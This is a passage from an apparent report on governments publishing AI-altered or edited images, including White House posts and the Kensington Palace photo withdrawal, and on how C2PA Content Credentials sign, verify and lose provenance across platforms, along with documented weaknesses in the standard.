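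Henry also conceded that the joke will fool some people. He said grandparents may not understand the meme but will ask their children or grandchildren about it because it looks real. Some surely will, but others will just believe it. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argued that many people would accept the picture because it came from a verified account at the highest level of government. The picture was therefore most likely to mislead people who still relied on the account.

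Satire may harm an official channel even when nobody mistakes it for a photograph. The White House posts cartoons, announcements and photographs of real events from the same X account, so viewers have to work out for themselves which kind each picture is, and a realistic one gives them few clues.

### Pictures presented as a record of events

Several pictures that President Trump shared in 2026 were realistic and had no obvious punchline. On 29 June he posted a picture of a golden eagle on a White House balcony and called the eagle a gift for the building's "250th Birthday Year". According to one detection tool, the picture was made or processed with Google's AI, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found no credible report that the eagle existed. *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift' to US* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the White House's X account also posted the picture.

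When China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived for a state visit in September, Trump posted a picture on his own platform, Truth Social, of the two men on the tarmac. Footage showed both first ladies with them, but neither appears in the picture. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* reported that neither Trump nor the White House had commented.

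News outlets then disagreed about who the woman in the background was, a question that publishing the original photo would have settled quickly. The Jerusalem Post thought she appeared to be Natalie Harp, a close aide to Trump. gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026), summarising a report by the photography site PetaPixel, says experts concluded that someone had replaced an official with Harp, citing mismatched lighting, skin tones and edges. IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Weird' AI-Style Photo Edits Out Melania* (2026) identified her as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, whose appearance seemed to have been altered. It added that no forensic analysis had established how the alteration was made.

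In October Trump posted before-and-after photographs of a White House column to show off restoration work. gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026), drawing on a report in The Verge, says Reddit users noticed that the "restored" column had different numbers of steps on its two sides, and that neither number matched the "before" picture. The two photographs also had suspiciously similar camera angles and fine details. Google's detection tool labelled the "after" picture "made or edited with OpenAI".

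That label does not show how much of the picture changed, and the restoration may well have taken place. But the photograph's only purpose was to prove that it had, and the edited version could not. A cartoon of the president as a builder would have conveyed the same boast without being presented as evidence.

These pictures could also make it easier to doubt genuine ones. In November 2026 Trump shared an AI-generated picture making light of the 2024 attempt to assassinate him. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, suggested on CNN that Trump might have undermined the credibility of the real photograph (Raw Story's *'Delusional' Trump's puzzling photo just undermined his own assassination story* (2026)). Raskin is a political opponent and offered no evidence that anyone's belief had changed. The real event is also unusually hard to doubt because news photographers took the best-known pictures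 of it, in front of a large crowd. An event that only a White House photographer had recorded would be easier to dismiss.

### Forged posts that look official

An account that publishes strange pictures is easier to imitate. If a government account never publishes AI-made pictures, every screenshot that shows it doing so is a forgery, and a viewer who knows the policy can ignore them all. If the account instead publishes ten such pictures a year and forgers make another thirty, a quarter of the screenshots are real, so viewers can no longer dismiss one because it is absurd and have to look it up.

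Fact-checkers now regularly check whether an official account really posted a picture. On 15 October 2026, a picture of Trump in a sauna with five bare-chested men spread on X, in what looked like a screenshot of a White House post. Lead Stories acknowledged that the real account had posted AI-generated images "more than once", so the picture's oddity did not show whether the post was real. Its staff searched the account's posts for that day and the day before, looked through archived copies in case someone had deleted the post, and checked for news coverage. A reverse image search led them to an account known for satire. Lead Stories published its article four days after the picture appeared.

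On 10 November the White House posted a picture of Trump in a black coat with the slogan "Patriots in control". Eight days later an X user shared a forged version in which his coat was red, like those of the British soldiers the American patriots fought, and mocked his team for choosing the wrong colour. The fact-checking site Lead Stories found the black-coated original on the White House's X and Facebook accounts. A detection tool also rated the red-coated version as AI-generated with 100% confidence, but this was weaker evidence of forgery because some genuine White House posts are AI-generated too. The press office did not reply to Lead Stories.

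Other forgeries that year included a White House post reading "Nintendo Lives Matter", which Lead Stories checked in August, and a picture of Trump in a uniform covered in medals. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, could not find the picture on Trump's Truth Social account.

The official memes seem likely to make such forgeries more believable, but nobody appears to have tested this. An experiment would have to show the same forged post to people who had seen real official memes and to people who had not. Some people who share forgeries may know they are fake, or not care. A false post is easier to check than a fake phone call because anyone can look at the account's public posts, but people who see only a screenshot rarely do.

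### The Princess of Wales and the news agencies

Kensington Palace, the office of the Prince and Princess of Wales, suffered much clearer damage from a much milder edit. The princess had abdominal surgery in January 2024 and stayed out of public view, and by late February rumours about her health were spreading widely. On 10 March, Mother's Day in Britain, the palace released a photograph of her smiling with her three children, which it said Prince William had taken. Within hours, viewers noticed that part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve was missing and that the zip on the princess's jacket did not line up.

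That evening the Associated Press, AFP, Reuters and Getty Images all withdrew the photograph. The Associated Press told its clients that on closer inspection it appeared "that the source has manipulated the image". Such a message, known as a kill notice, instructs newspapers and broadcasters to stop using a picture and remove it from their systems. PA, the British agency, withdrew the photograph the next day after the palace failed to clarify what had happened. The princess then apologised on X, saying that like many amateur photographers she occasionally experimented with editing. The palace did not release the original.

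The withdrawal followed from rules the agencies apply to their own photographers. The Associated Press allows cropping and modest adjustments to tone and colour in news photographs, but forbids adding or removing anything. A handout, a picture an organisation supplies free of charge, is a particular problem because nobody from the agency was there when it was taken. The agency can look for visible flaws and credit the picture to its source, but otherwise it has to trust whoever sent it. Clients pay the agencies largely for pictures they can print without checking, so an altered handout damages the agency too.

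A few days later Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, said on a BBC radio programme that the palace was "absolutely not" still a trusted source. He said AFP rarely withdrew pictures for manipulation, and that the previous cases had come from the state news agencies of North Korea and Iran. AFP also told its staff to take more care with pictures from sources they normally trusted.

People soon began to doubt the palace's older pictures too. Getty Images started reviewing earlier handouts and added a note that the source had digitally enhanced a photograph, released in 2023, of Queen Elizabeth II with her grandchildren and great-grandchildren. The picture had attracted little attention for almost a year.

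The suspicion also spread to later, genuine material. On 18 March *The Sun* published a video of the princess at a farm shop, and some people online insisted that she was a double. On 22 March she announced in a video filmed by the BBC that she had cancer. People claimed that the video was AI-generated, pointing to a ring that seemed to vanish and a background that seemed too still. Digital forensics experts found no sign that it was synthetic.

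The edited photograph only partly explains this. The rumours began before the photograph was published, and the palace had said little for weeks, as Gabon's government had done about President Bongo. Researchers at Cardiff University later linked some of the accounts that amplified the rumours to a Russian influence operation. But the edit gave people who already suspected a cover-up a documented example to cite, shortly before the palace needed the public to believe a video.

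Agencies have punished governments for cosmetic edits before. In November 2008 the Associated Press suspended its use of photographs from the US Defense Department after the army supplied a portrait of General Ann Dunwoody with an American flag inserted behind her. As with the palace, the penalty was for altering the picture, whether or not the change misled anyone about something important. That makes the rule easy to apply and hard to dispute, although it sometimes punishes cosmetic edits as severely as deceptive ones.

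This outside penalty works best on institutions that need agencies to distribute their pictures. The palace therefore suffered more for editing a family portrait than the White House did in January 2026 for adding tears to a defendant's face in an arrest photograph. The White House posted the picture directly to its followers. Agencies could refuse to distribute it, and their reporters could expose it, but no editor could recall it from people's feeds. Coverage of the scandal also gave the picture more attention, which Henry regards as a benefit.

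### Has anyone measured the loss of trust?

No published poll or experiment seems to have measured how much trust the White House or Kensington Palace lost because of an altered picture. The Partnership for Public Service recorded its fall in Americans' trust over a year that included the Levy Armstrong episode, but also the protests and shootings in Minneapolis and much else, so the fall is almost no evidence of one photograph's effect. A video headline in The Independent's *Trump's use of AI images sparks alarm and misinformation fears* refers to a majority of voters disapproving of Trump's AI images, but people can disapprove of a picture as undignified and still believe the next announcement from the same account.

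The closest experiments measured trust in things other than official channels. In 2020 the communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions fooled few people, but they left more viewers unsure what to believe than a version that revealed the deception. Viewers who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The result fits Wolf and colleagues' findings on labelled AI videos, but neither study used a government account or tested whether people came to distrust a particular source.

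Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could show everyone the same genuine official photograph or emergency warning, but first tell some participants that the same account had earlier published an altered picture. They could also vary whether the account had apologized and attached the original, stayed silent, or replied that the memes would continue. Comparing the groups' belief in the warning would show how much the altered picture reduces belief when the government most needs people to listen, and how much of that loss an apology reverses.

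## How a government signs a photograph or video

The news agencies that withdrew Kensington Palace's Mother's Day photograph had no record of its edits. Content Credentials would have given them one, showing which tools were used on the file and who was responsible for the result. To see how such a record is made, suppose a ministry photographer takes a picture of a minister inspecting a flood barrier.

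### From the camera to the press office

The photographer uses a camera that supports Content Credentials. As the camera saves a picture, it writes a manifest into the same file. A manifest consists mainly of statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera that records details about itself and a thumbnail of the image. C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard kinds of assertion, and every manifest must contain two of them. One lists what the signer says happened to the file, such as "created", "edited" or "published", and the other ties the manifest to that file.

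The photographer then crops and brightens the picture. On export, the editing software makes a second manifest that lists both edits and keeps the camera's manifest in the file's history. The software also checks the camera's manifest and records the result. Viewers can't fully repeat that check, because the exported file no longer contains the uncropped picture. They have to rely on the software's record unless the ministry releases the original.

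If the photographer crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, nothing records the crop. According to C2PA, the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop. An empty edit history is therefore weak evidence that nobody edited the picture.

Finally, the press office adds a statement that it published the picture, and signs the file. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the NSA and its British, Australian and Canadian counterparts, advises organisations that they can add credentials at capture, during editing or just before publication. A ministry that cannot afford new cameras can start with the last option. Its signature will then show that it released the file, but the manifest will contain no independent record of what happened earlier.

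Some of the record may be sensitive, such as the location of a military site or the photographer's name. The standard lets a later signer remove such statements, provided the new manifest discloses the removal. Nobody can remove the list of actions or the data that ties the record to the file this way, because checking tools treat that as an error. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that products built on the standard could still override some of its privacy protections.

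### From hash to signature

A hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, links the manifest to the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.

The signing tool works in three steps:

1. It calculates the hash of the file, leaving out the space the manifest will occupy, and writes it into a statement.
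2. It calculates a hash of every statement and lists these hashes in a summary, which the standard calls the claim.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key.

The signature is a code calculated from the claim and the secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to test whether the signature fits the claim, but not to produce new signatures.

If a forger paints the minister out of the picture, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the forger corrects the statement containing that hash, the statement no longer matches the claim, and if the forger corrects the claim, the signature is no longer valid. Making a new valid signature requires the ministry's secret key.

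This protection has a small gap because the specification lets the signer leave traditional metadata, such as the caption field that photo agencies use, out of the hash. Someone could then rewrite the caption without breaking the signature, although a checking tool can note that the hash does not cover everything. A ministry can close the gap by putting the caption inside the manifest.

The ministry also has to guard the key, because an intruder who controlled its signing system could issue false pictures with valid signatures, much as the intruder on the SEC's X account could post false news under the agency's name.

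### Who vouches for the ministry

A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner. An issuer called a certificate authority confirms who holds the key in a file called a certificate. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, and a larger issuer may vouch for that key. A checking tool follows this chain until it reaches an issuer on its trust list. Web browsers check the certificates of websites in the same way.

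C2PA's own trust list mainly concerns tools. The issuers on it provide certificates for cameras and software that meet C2PA's requirements, according to *Trust lists* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that publishes free software for the standard. DigiCert, a certificate company, checks both the organisation and whether its product is on C2PA's list of approved products. The main signature therefore often identifies the maker of the camera or editing program, and anyone with an approved phone can get the same "trusted" result as a ministry.

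A second signature inside the manifest can identify the ministry. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* sets out how a person or organisation signs a list of the manifest's statements with its own credential. SSL.com's *C2PA*, a sales page from a company that issues both kinds of certificate, lists the tool's certificate as required and the organisation's as optional. The organisation's certificate matters more for an official photograph, because readers want to know whether the ministry published the picture, not which program it used.

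Someone still has to confirm that the key belongs to the ministry. The IPTC, the news industry's standards body, does this for news publishers. According to its *Media Provenance*, publishers apply, prove their identity and join a list that checking tools can use. The IPTC reports that France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, signs its daily news programmes with a certificate on that list. Certificates stay on the list after they expire, so people can still check old material.

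A government could copy this arrangement by having, for example, the office that vets applicants for official web addresses check ministries' keys and publish a list of them. But the list would have little effect unless makers of checking tools included it. The C2PA specification recommends that tools offer some lists maintained by outside bodies and let users add others. Tools may also provide a personal "address book" of signers, which only the user may fill. Few citizens will adjust such settings, so which ministries a tool recognises will largely depend on the lists it accepts by default.

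### Why states care who keeps the list

C2PA is a non-profit project under the Linux Foundation. In January 2025 the NSA listed eleven members of C2PA's steering committee. Ten were companies, most of them American, and the other was the BBC. C2PA chose to create its own trust list rather than use an existing one, such as the EU's list of approved issuers for electronic signatures. It argues that the provenance of media is a different problem and that control over who may issue credentials is essential.

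The history of website certificates suggests what could go wrong for a state that signs its media. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for many of the Dutch government's websites, and created hundreds of false ones. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the government had to replace its own in a hurry. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install a certificate that let officials read their encrypted traffic, and Google and Mozilla blocked it. In both cases foreign organisations protected users, but they also decided whether a state's certificates would work.

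Signed media would raise the same question, perhaps during a war or a sanctions dispute. If two rival governments each claimed to run a country's foreign ministry, whoever kept the list would have to accept one, both or neither.

A government that ran the only list of official signers could refuse to certify an opposition-held city, or certify a false key in that city's name. It is probably safest for states to identify their own bodies on public lists, and for tool makers to accept those lists under published rules and explain why when they drop one.

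### The conformance programme and its security levels

A certificate is of little use if the camera using it doesn't keep its signing key secure. C2PA therefore launched a conformance programme on 4 June 2025 to assess tools that create credentials, tools that check them and companies that issue certificates. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and the programme had a queue.

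C2PA tells buyers that a listing is an independent sign that a product works correctly, but this may overstate what the early listings show. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), participants in the first phase declared for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes an application with a legal agreement, diagrams and documentation, which staff discuss with the applicant. A ministry buying a system should still ask for a demonstration with its own files.

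The programme has two security levels, which indicate how confident a checker can be that the tool signed only what it should have. The issuer writes the level into the certificate. A product's design determines the highest level it can reach, but an individual device may get a lower one. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* names Google's Pixel 10 phone as the first device to reach the higher level.

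The level matters most for cameras, which their owners can take apart. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance. It recommends storing keys in a secure enclave, a part of the chip that the rest of the device cannot read. The signature from the ministry photographer's expensive professional camera may therefore deserve less confidence than a phone's.

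### What a checking tool reports

A reader can check the signature on the flood-barrier photograph by uploading the file to a free verification website, or by clicking an icon if the page displaying the picture supports one. The result depends on what has happened to the file since the ministry signed it.

| What happened | What the tool should report |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file, and the signer's issuer is on the trust list | Trusted, with the signer, the time and the recorded edits |
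| Someone changed a detail in the picture | Invalid, because the hash does not match |
| Someone removed the manifest | No Content Credentials found |
| A forger replaced the manifest with one signed by an unknown issuer | Valid, but not trusted |
| The issuer had withdrawn the certificate before the ministry signed | Invalid, because the certificate was no longer good |
| The issuer withdrew it later, and the manifest has a trusted time-stamp | Still trusted |
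| The issuer withdrew it later, and there is no time-stamp | Invalid, if the tool checks the certificate's status |

A failed hash check does not show the cause. Editing the minister out of a picture, saving it at slightly lower quality, and pairing it with the wrong manifest all produce the same error. The specification discourages tools from displaying the contents of an invalid manifest. Tools that do so must warn readers not to attribute those contents to the signer.

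A missing manifest gives even less information, because the tool gives the same result for a genuine photograph that lost its manifest on a social media platform, a picture from before the ministry began signing, and a forgery. The NSA and its partners warn that a lack of credentials should not automatically make a picture less trustworthy. They also argue that a person who signs everything makes it harder for a forger to pass off an unsigned picture as that person's. A ministry gains that advantage only if it signs consistently and the public knows it.

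A manifest can be "valid" even if its signer is unknown. Anyone can create a certificate with a ministry's name on it and use it to sign a file correctly. The NSA report notes that an early version of the standard treated such certificates as trusted, a flaw that C2PA has since corrected. Readers could still make the same mistake if they see "valid" and don't check who signed the file.

Issuers revoke (withdraw) certificates when a key may have leaked or the holder no longer qualifies. The checking tool can query the issuer over the internet to find out whether it has revoked a certificate. The specification makes this query optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. The signing tool can avoid this privacy risk by storing in the manifest, when it signs, the issuer's confirmation that the certificate has not been revoked.

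A time-stamp lets a photograph's signature pass verification after the signing certificate expires. The signing tool sends a hash to an outside service, which returns a signed record of the time. That record later shows that the ministry signed while its certificate was valid. Without a time-stamp, the manifest fails the check once the certificate expires, so a press office that skips this step could find its whole archive failing even though no file has changed.

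### Finding a lost manifest

The C2PA standard includes two ways to recover a manifest that a file has lost. Both work only if someone has already stored a copy in a searchable repository.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the image or sound. It can't hold a whole manifest, so it usually holds an identifier that a tool can look up. Because the watermark alters the picture, the ministry's software has to add it before calculating the hash. A good watermark can survive a screenshot, and the NSA report mentions experiments that recovered credentials from printed photographs.

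The other is a fingerprint, a code calculated from how the picture looks. It adds nothing to the picture and, unlike the hash, stays much the same when someone compresses or slightly edits the picture. A tool compares it with stored fingerprints, much as a music app identifies a song from a short sample. The search can return a different photograph that looks similar, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

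A recovered manifest leads the reader to what the ministry signed, although the damaged copy still fails the check because its hash is wrong. Suppose someone edits an official arrest photograph to make the person appear to be crying, as the White House did in January 2026. If the watermark survives the edit, it points to the original's manifest, and the reader can compare the two pictures. The manifest may contain only a thumbnail, so the ministry also has to keep the full picture. The NSA report recommends keeping originals in secure, preferably read-only storage that people can search.

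Young and colleagues consider a securely signed manifest with a watermark the most reliable combination. They see fingerprints as a tool for investigators, since storage is costly and matches need human review. Skilled attackers can remove a watermark or copy it onto another picture, and Young and colleagues expect hostile states to be able to defeat all three methods. There is no central repository. Each repository's operator sets its own rules, and in 2025 C2PA's members were still discussing how a tool should find the right repository.

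### What the signature proves

If the ministry's own signature passes the check, someone with access to its key signed the file, and the parts that the hash covers have not changed since. An opponent therefore cannot plausibly claim that a stranger forged the photograph.

The signature would be valid even if the ministry had staged the minister's inspection of the flood barrier or named the wrong town in the caption. If the White House had signed its altered arrest photograph, that signature would also have been valid. A signature from the camera adds some evidence that a lens captured the image, but someone could have photographed a synthetic picture on a screen.

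Government signing also does little to authenticate leaked recordings. Whoever secretly records a minister won't have the ministry's key, so the minister can still call the recording fake. A camera or phone that signs at capture might help that person show the recording is real, at the risk of exposing them.

### How a manifest records the use of AI

The list of actions in a manifest can include a field, digitalSourceType, that identifies material from an AI system. An image generator that supports the standard records that it created the file with AI, adds its own name and the time, and signs the manifest. It can also store the prompt. Editing tools can record AI changes in a similar way, whether major or minor.

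A fully synthetic picture can therefore have a perfect, trusted manifest. A badge on an official video does not mean that a camera filmed it. Readers have to open the details to find out, and even those may be unclear, because "Edited with AI" could describe removing grain from a dark photograph or adding a person who was not there. Young and colleagues suggest that verification websites show where in the picture the edits are.

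The statement also depends on staff cooperation. A member of staff can take a screenshot of an AI-made picture, which copies the image without its manifest, and put the screenshot through the ministry's signing system. The new manifest will list the picture as published, with no mention of AI. A ministry with an abstention rule could set its system to reject files whose manifests record AI generation. That would catch a designer who carelessly used a downloaded AI illustration, but not an official determined to deceive.

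### Text, documents and live video

Content Credentials also work with common video and audio formats, PDFs and Office files. Documents are the easiest of these for many ministries to sign, because PDFs have supported signatures with the same type of certificate since about 2000. When someone adds to a signed PDF, the file can keep the earlier version's manifest next to the new one.

Plain text is harder to sign because it has nowhere obvious to put a manifest. C2PA (2026) announced support for it in version 2.3 of the standard. One method, which PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes, encodes the manifest in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. According to a document on the Unicode Consortium's website, the method breaks the rules for how software should use those characters. Another option is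 to watermark the wording itself, but Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing defeats such watermarks and that they work poorly on short passages, such as most official posts. A signed web page or PDF that readers can look up is a better anchor for an announcement.

Because the tool cannot wait for a live broadcast to end before calculating a hash, it hashes and signs segments of about one to ten seconds, according to Irdeto, a video security company. In one method, the start of the stream carries the manifest and temporary keys, and the player uses those keys to check each segment as it arrives. If the broadcaster and the player both support the method, a viewer of a minister's emergency address could learn within seconds that someone had replaced part of it. A phone call has no file or player of this kind, so Content Credentials would not have helped the New Hampshire voters who heard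 the fake Biden voice.

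## Where a signature is lost or misread

A citizen who downloads the flood-barrier photograph from the ministry's website can check its signature, provided the site serves the file that the press office signed. Most people will instead see a copy made by a platform, a newspaper or a relative. Whether the signature helps them depends on how much of it survived the copying and how their phone presents what remains.

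### From the ministry's website to a phone

A picture can lose its signature while still on the ministry's own site. Publishing software commonly makes smaller copies of each picture for phones, and those copies have no manifest unless the software supports Content Credentials. Some hosting companies, such as Cloudflare, offer a setting that preserves credentials, but someone at the ministry has to know about it and switch it on.

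Screenshots don't preserve the manifest, and WhatsApp and similar apps compress photographs before sending them, which usually removes embedded information. The sender can avoid this by attaching the photograph as a document, but people forwarding a flood picture to a family group rarely do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says credentials are also lost through most upload routes and calls them "silent when absent".

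*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure of these losses called durability, the probability that a checker can still recover a signal after the processing it undergoes on its route, given that the checker could recover it at the start. If 20 of every 100 copies of the flood photograph that people see are the original file, and the other 80 have passed through apps that strip the manifest, the manifest's durability is 0.2, however good the cryptography is. A ministry could estimate this figure by posting a signed test picture on each channel it uses, downloading the copies and checking them.

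### What platforms keep and show

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to read. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

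Larger tests have since measured how often platforms automatically label AI-made uploads. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put up 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms in October 2025, and repeated the test with more than 200 files in March 2026. In the newest test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 files with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms on 21 September 2026. Fifteen of the files carried provenance signals that free checking tools could detect.

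| Test | Date | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator | March 2026 | More than 200 files on 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

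Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% may partly reflect the choice of files. Indicator used only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, which do not all mark their output in the same way. Meta AI writes its mark into an older metadata field, and IPTC reports that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta images that Instagram recognised. Support can also vary over time. YouTube labelled all the OpenAI files in March but missed the OpenAI video in September, although the two teams may have used different OpenAI products.

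When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files from the platforms, most of the original provenance signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools check for had survived. Google's is an invisible watermark, so the result supports adding one to official pictures. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, including as Content Credentials. A picture downloaded from TikTok may therefore have a manifest from TikTok rather than from the original publisher.

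All these tests used AI-made files, and no published test seems to have followed a signed government photograph across platforms. Platforms probably handle official pictures worse than these results suggest, because they mainly check credentials to find AI content, and a photograph from a ministry's camera has none to label. LinkedIn is an exception because it displays any credentials it finds, according to the review of platform policies in *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026).

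Google's spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption would take time. Brendan Quinn, who runs the IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to do it tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Young and colleagues explain that from January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to check uploads for standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and tell users when it reliably indicates that AI or a camera made the content.

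Young and colleagues worry that platforms will comply by displaying any provenance data they find, including older, unsigned kinds of metadata. Anyone can rewrite the date in such metadata, so a platform could show a genuine photograph of an old disaster with apparent evidence that the disaster happened today.

### How often a check deserves confidence

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude if a publisher used every available protection. They assumed that the publisher makes and signs the file on a secure server, adds an invisible watermark, stores a fingerprint, and keeps databases that link all three. The manifest can match the file, not match it, or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible results, including a failure to reach the database. They count 60 combinations that errors or attacks could produce, and only 20 of them support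 high confidence that the file is the one the publisher signed.

Those 20 combinations come down to two situations. Either the file still has its manifest and the hash matches, or the manifest is missing but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file. Both require an exact match, which is hard to meet on social media because ordinary compression changes the hash. After compression, a watermark that leads to the ministry's manifest gives only a low-confidence result.

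Some combinations are far more common than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. For now, Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no usable provenance.

One proposal is for public checking tools to show only high-confidence results by default and leave weaker signals to investigators, who know how such signals fail. This would protect people from trusting a doubtful match, but a citizen with a compressed copy of a genuine official photograph would get no help unless the tool also showed the ministry's original for comparison.

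### When a valid result misleads

A checking tool can also report the manifest correctly and still mislead the reader. If someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, the tool records that AI edited it. A website that reduces this record to "AI" makes the real photograph look fabricated. Young and colleagues describe this as a way to discredit a picture deliberately, and a minister could cite the label as supposed evidence that an embarrassing photograph is fake. It can also happen by accident, because some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising. Young and colleagues want verification websites to mark the edited area and show a thumbnail of the original, so that readers can judge whether the edit mattered.

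The reverse error is a synthetic picture signed as a camera photograph. In September 2025, a week after Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described a flaw that let the camera sign a photograph it should have rejected. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Adam Horshack, a Nikon user, then showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI image.

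Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues checked the image with two tools that C2PA lists as conforming to its standard. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Camera makers are trying to make false camera statements harder to produce. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a depth check, which can show that the camera faced a three-dimensional scene rather than a picture on a screen. As of December 2026 it covers only still photographs, so it would not help with a ministry's videos.

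A thief who steals a signing certificate can attach false statements to media until someone reports the theft and checking tools act on the report. A certificate can also indicate more security than the device provides. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of an ordinary computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that assembles the manifest. A ministry should therefore sign on a well-guarded server rather than on staff laptops.

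These failures do less harm to a reader who checks the signer's name. The Nikon flaw let someone falsely claim that a camera had taken a picture, but it did not give anyone the ministry's key. It could have fooled a reader who looked only for a badge, but not one who checked that the ministry had signed the picture.

### The case against the specifications

In an April 2026 paper, Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the problems come from C2PA's specifications as well as from carelessly built products. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the NSA, which published guidance on using Content Credentials in 2025. They tested several checking tools and examined the core of the standard with formal methods, which use software to search systematically for sequences of steps that would break a security guarantee. They conclude that nobody should yet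 rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

C2PA's specifications state that a conforming tool can detect two kinds of change: changes to the manifest and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. Golaszewski and colleagues add three goals that they consider essential: signing and checking tools should agree on the time of signing, different checking tools should agree about the same file, and a tool should detect a change to any part of the file. They judge that the standard achieves none of these five goals.

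The most serious problem for official pictures may be that someone can replace the time-stamp. The time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to it, so checking tools will display the new date without a warning. An official photograph of last year's flood could then appear to show this year's. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend also recording the time in a signed statement, which an outsider cannot change.

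The location recorded in a signed photograph can also be falsified. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves GPS data outside the hash so that the owner can remove it later for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed Pixel photograph, and a conforming tool displayed the false location without a warning.

The paper also describes an image that Arizona's Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections, signed in a pilot programme. The image passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. American law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months, so a signature that lapses within a year would not last as long as the record it is meant to protect.

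The standard works better in everyday use than "none of the five" suggests. The failure to check for revoked certificates affects every goal, but it matters only after someone has stolen or misused a key. Until then, a forger cannot remove the minister from the flood-barrier picture without breaking the signature, and Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound. Their objections matter most where the date or place is in dispute, or where a signature must remain trustworthy for years, as in a court or an archive.

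C2PA doesn't appear to have published a reply. Golaszewski and colleagues write that Google's phone and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. They also argue that published lists of withdrawn certificates, which C2PA forbids, would protect privacy better than the optional live queries it allows.

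The Microsoft study gives some idea of how C2PA's insiders see these problems, because Andrew Jenks, C2PA's executive chair, co-wrote it. Young and colleagues credit the conformance programme with providing transparent assurance across the industry, while Golaszewski and colleagues say it certifies products without examining their code or testing what they do. But the two groups agree on a good deal. Young and colleagues also want trust lists updated promptly after incidents, and they urge C2PA to support sustained attempts to break its specifications.

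### Whether people notice and understand the record

There is little research on how people use provenance information, and the best-known experiment is now rather old. In 2023 Kevin Feng and colleagues, in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, studied how 595 people in the United States and Britain judged social media posts with provenance information attached. The information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it showed that a picture combined several images. But when the information was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest pictures. They tended to confuse the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the picture.

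The result for invalid records matters because a harmless change to a file can invalidate its record. If a platform compresses an official photograph but leaves the manifest in place, viewers may see a warning on a genuine picture. Removing the manifest as well might do the ministry less damage.

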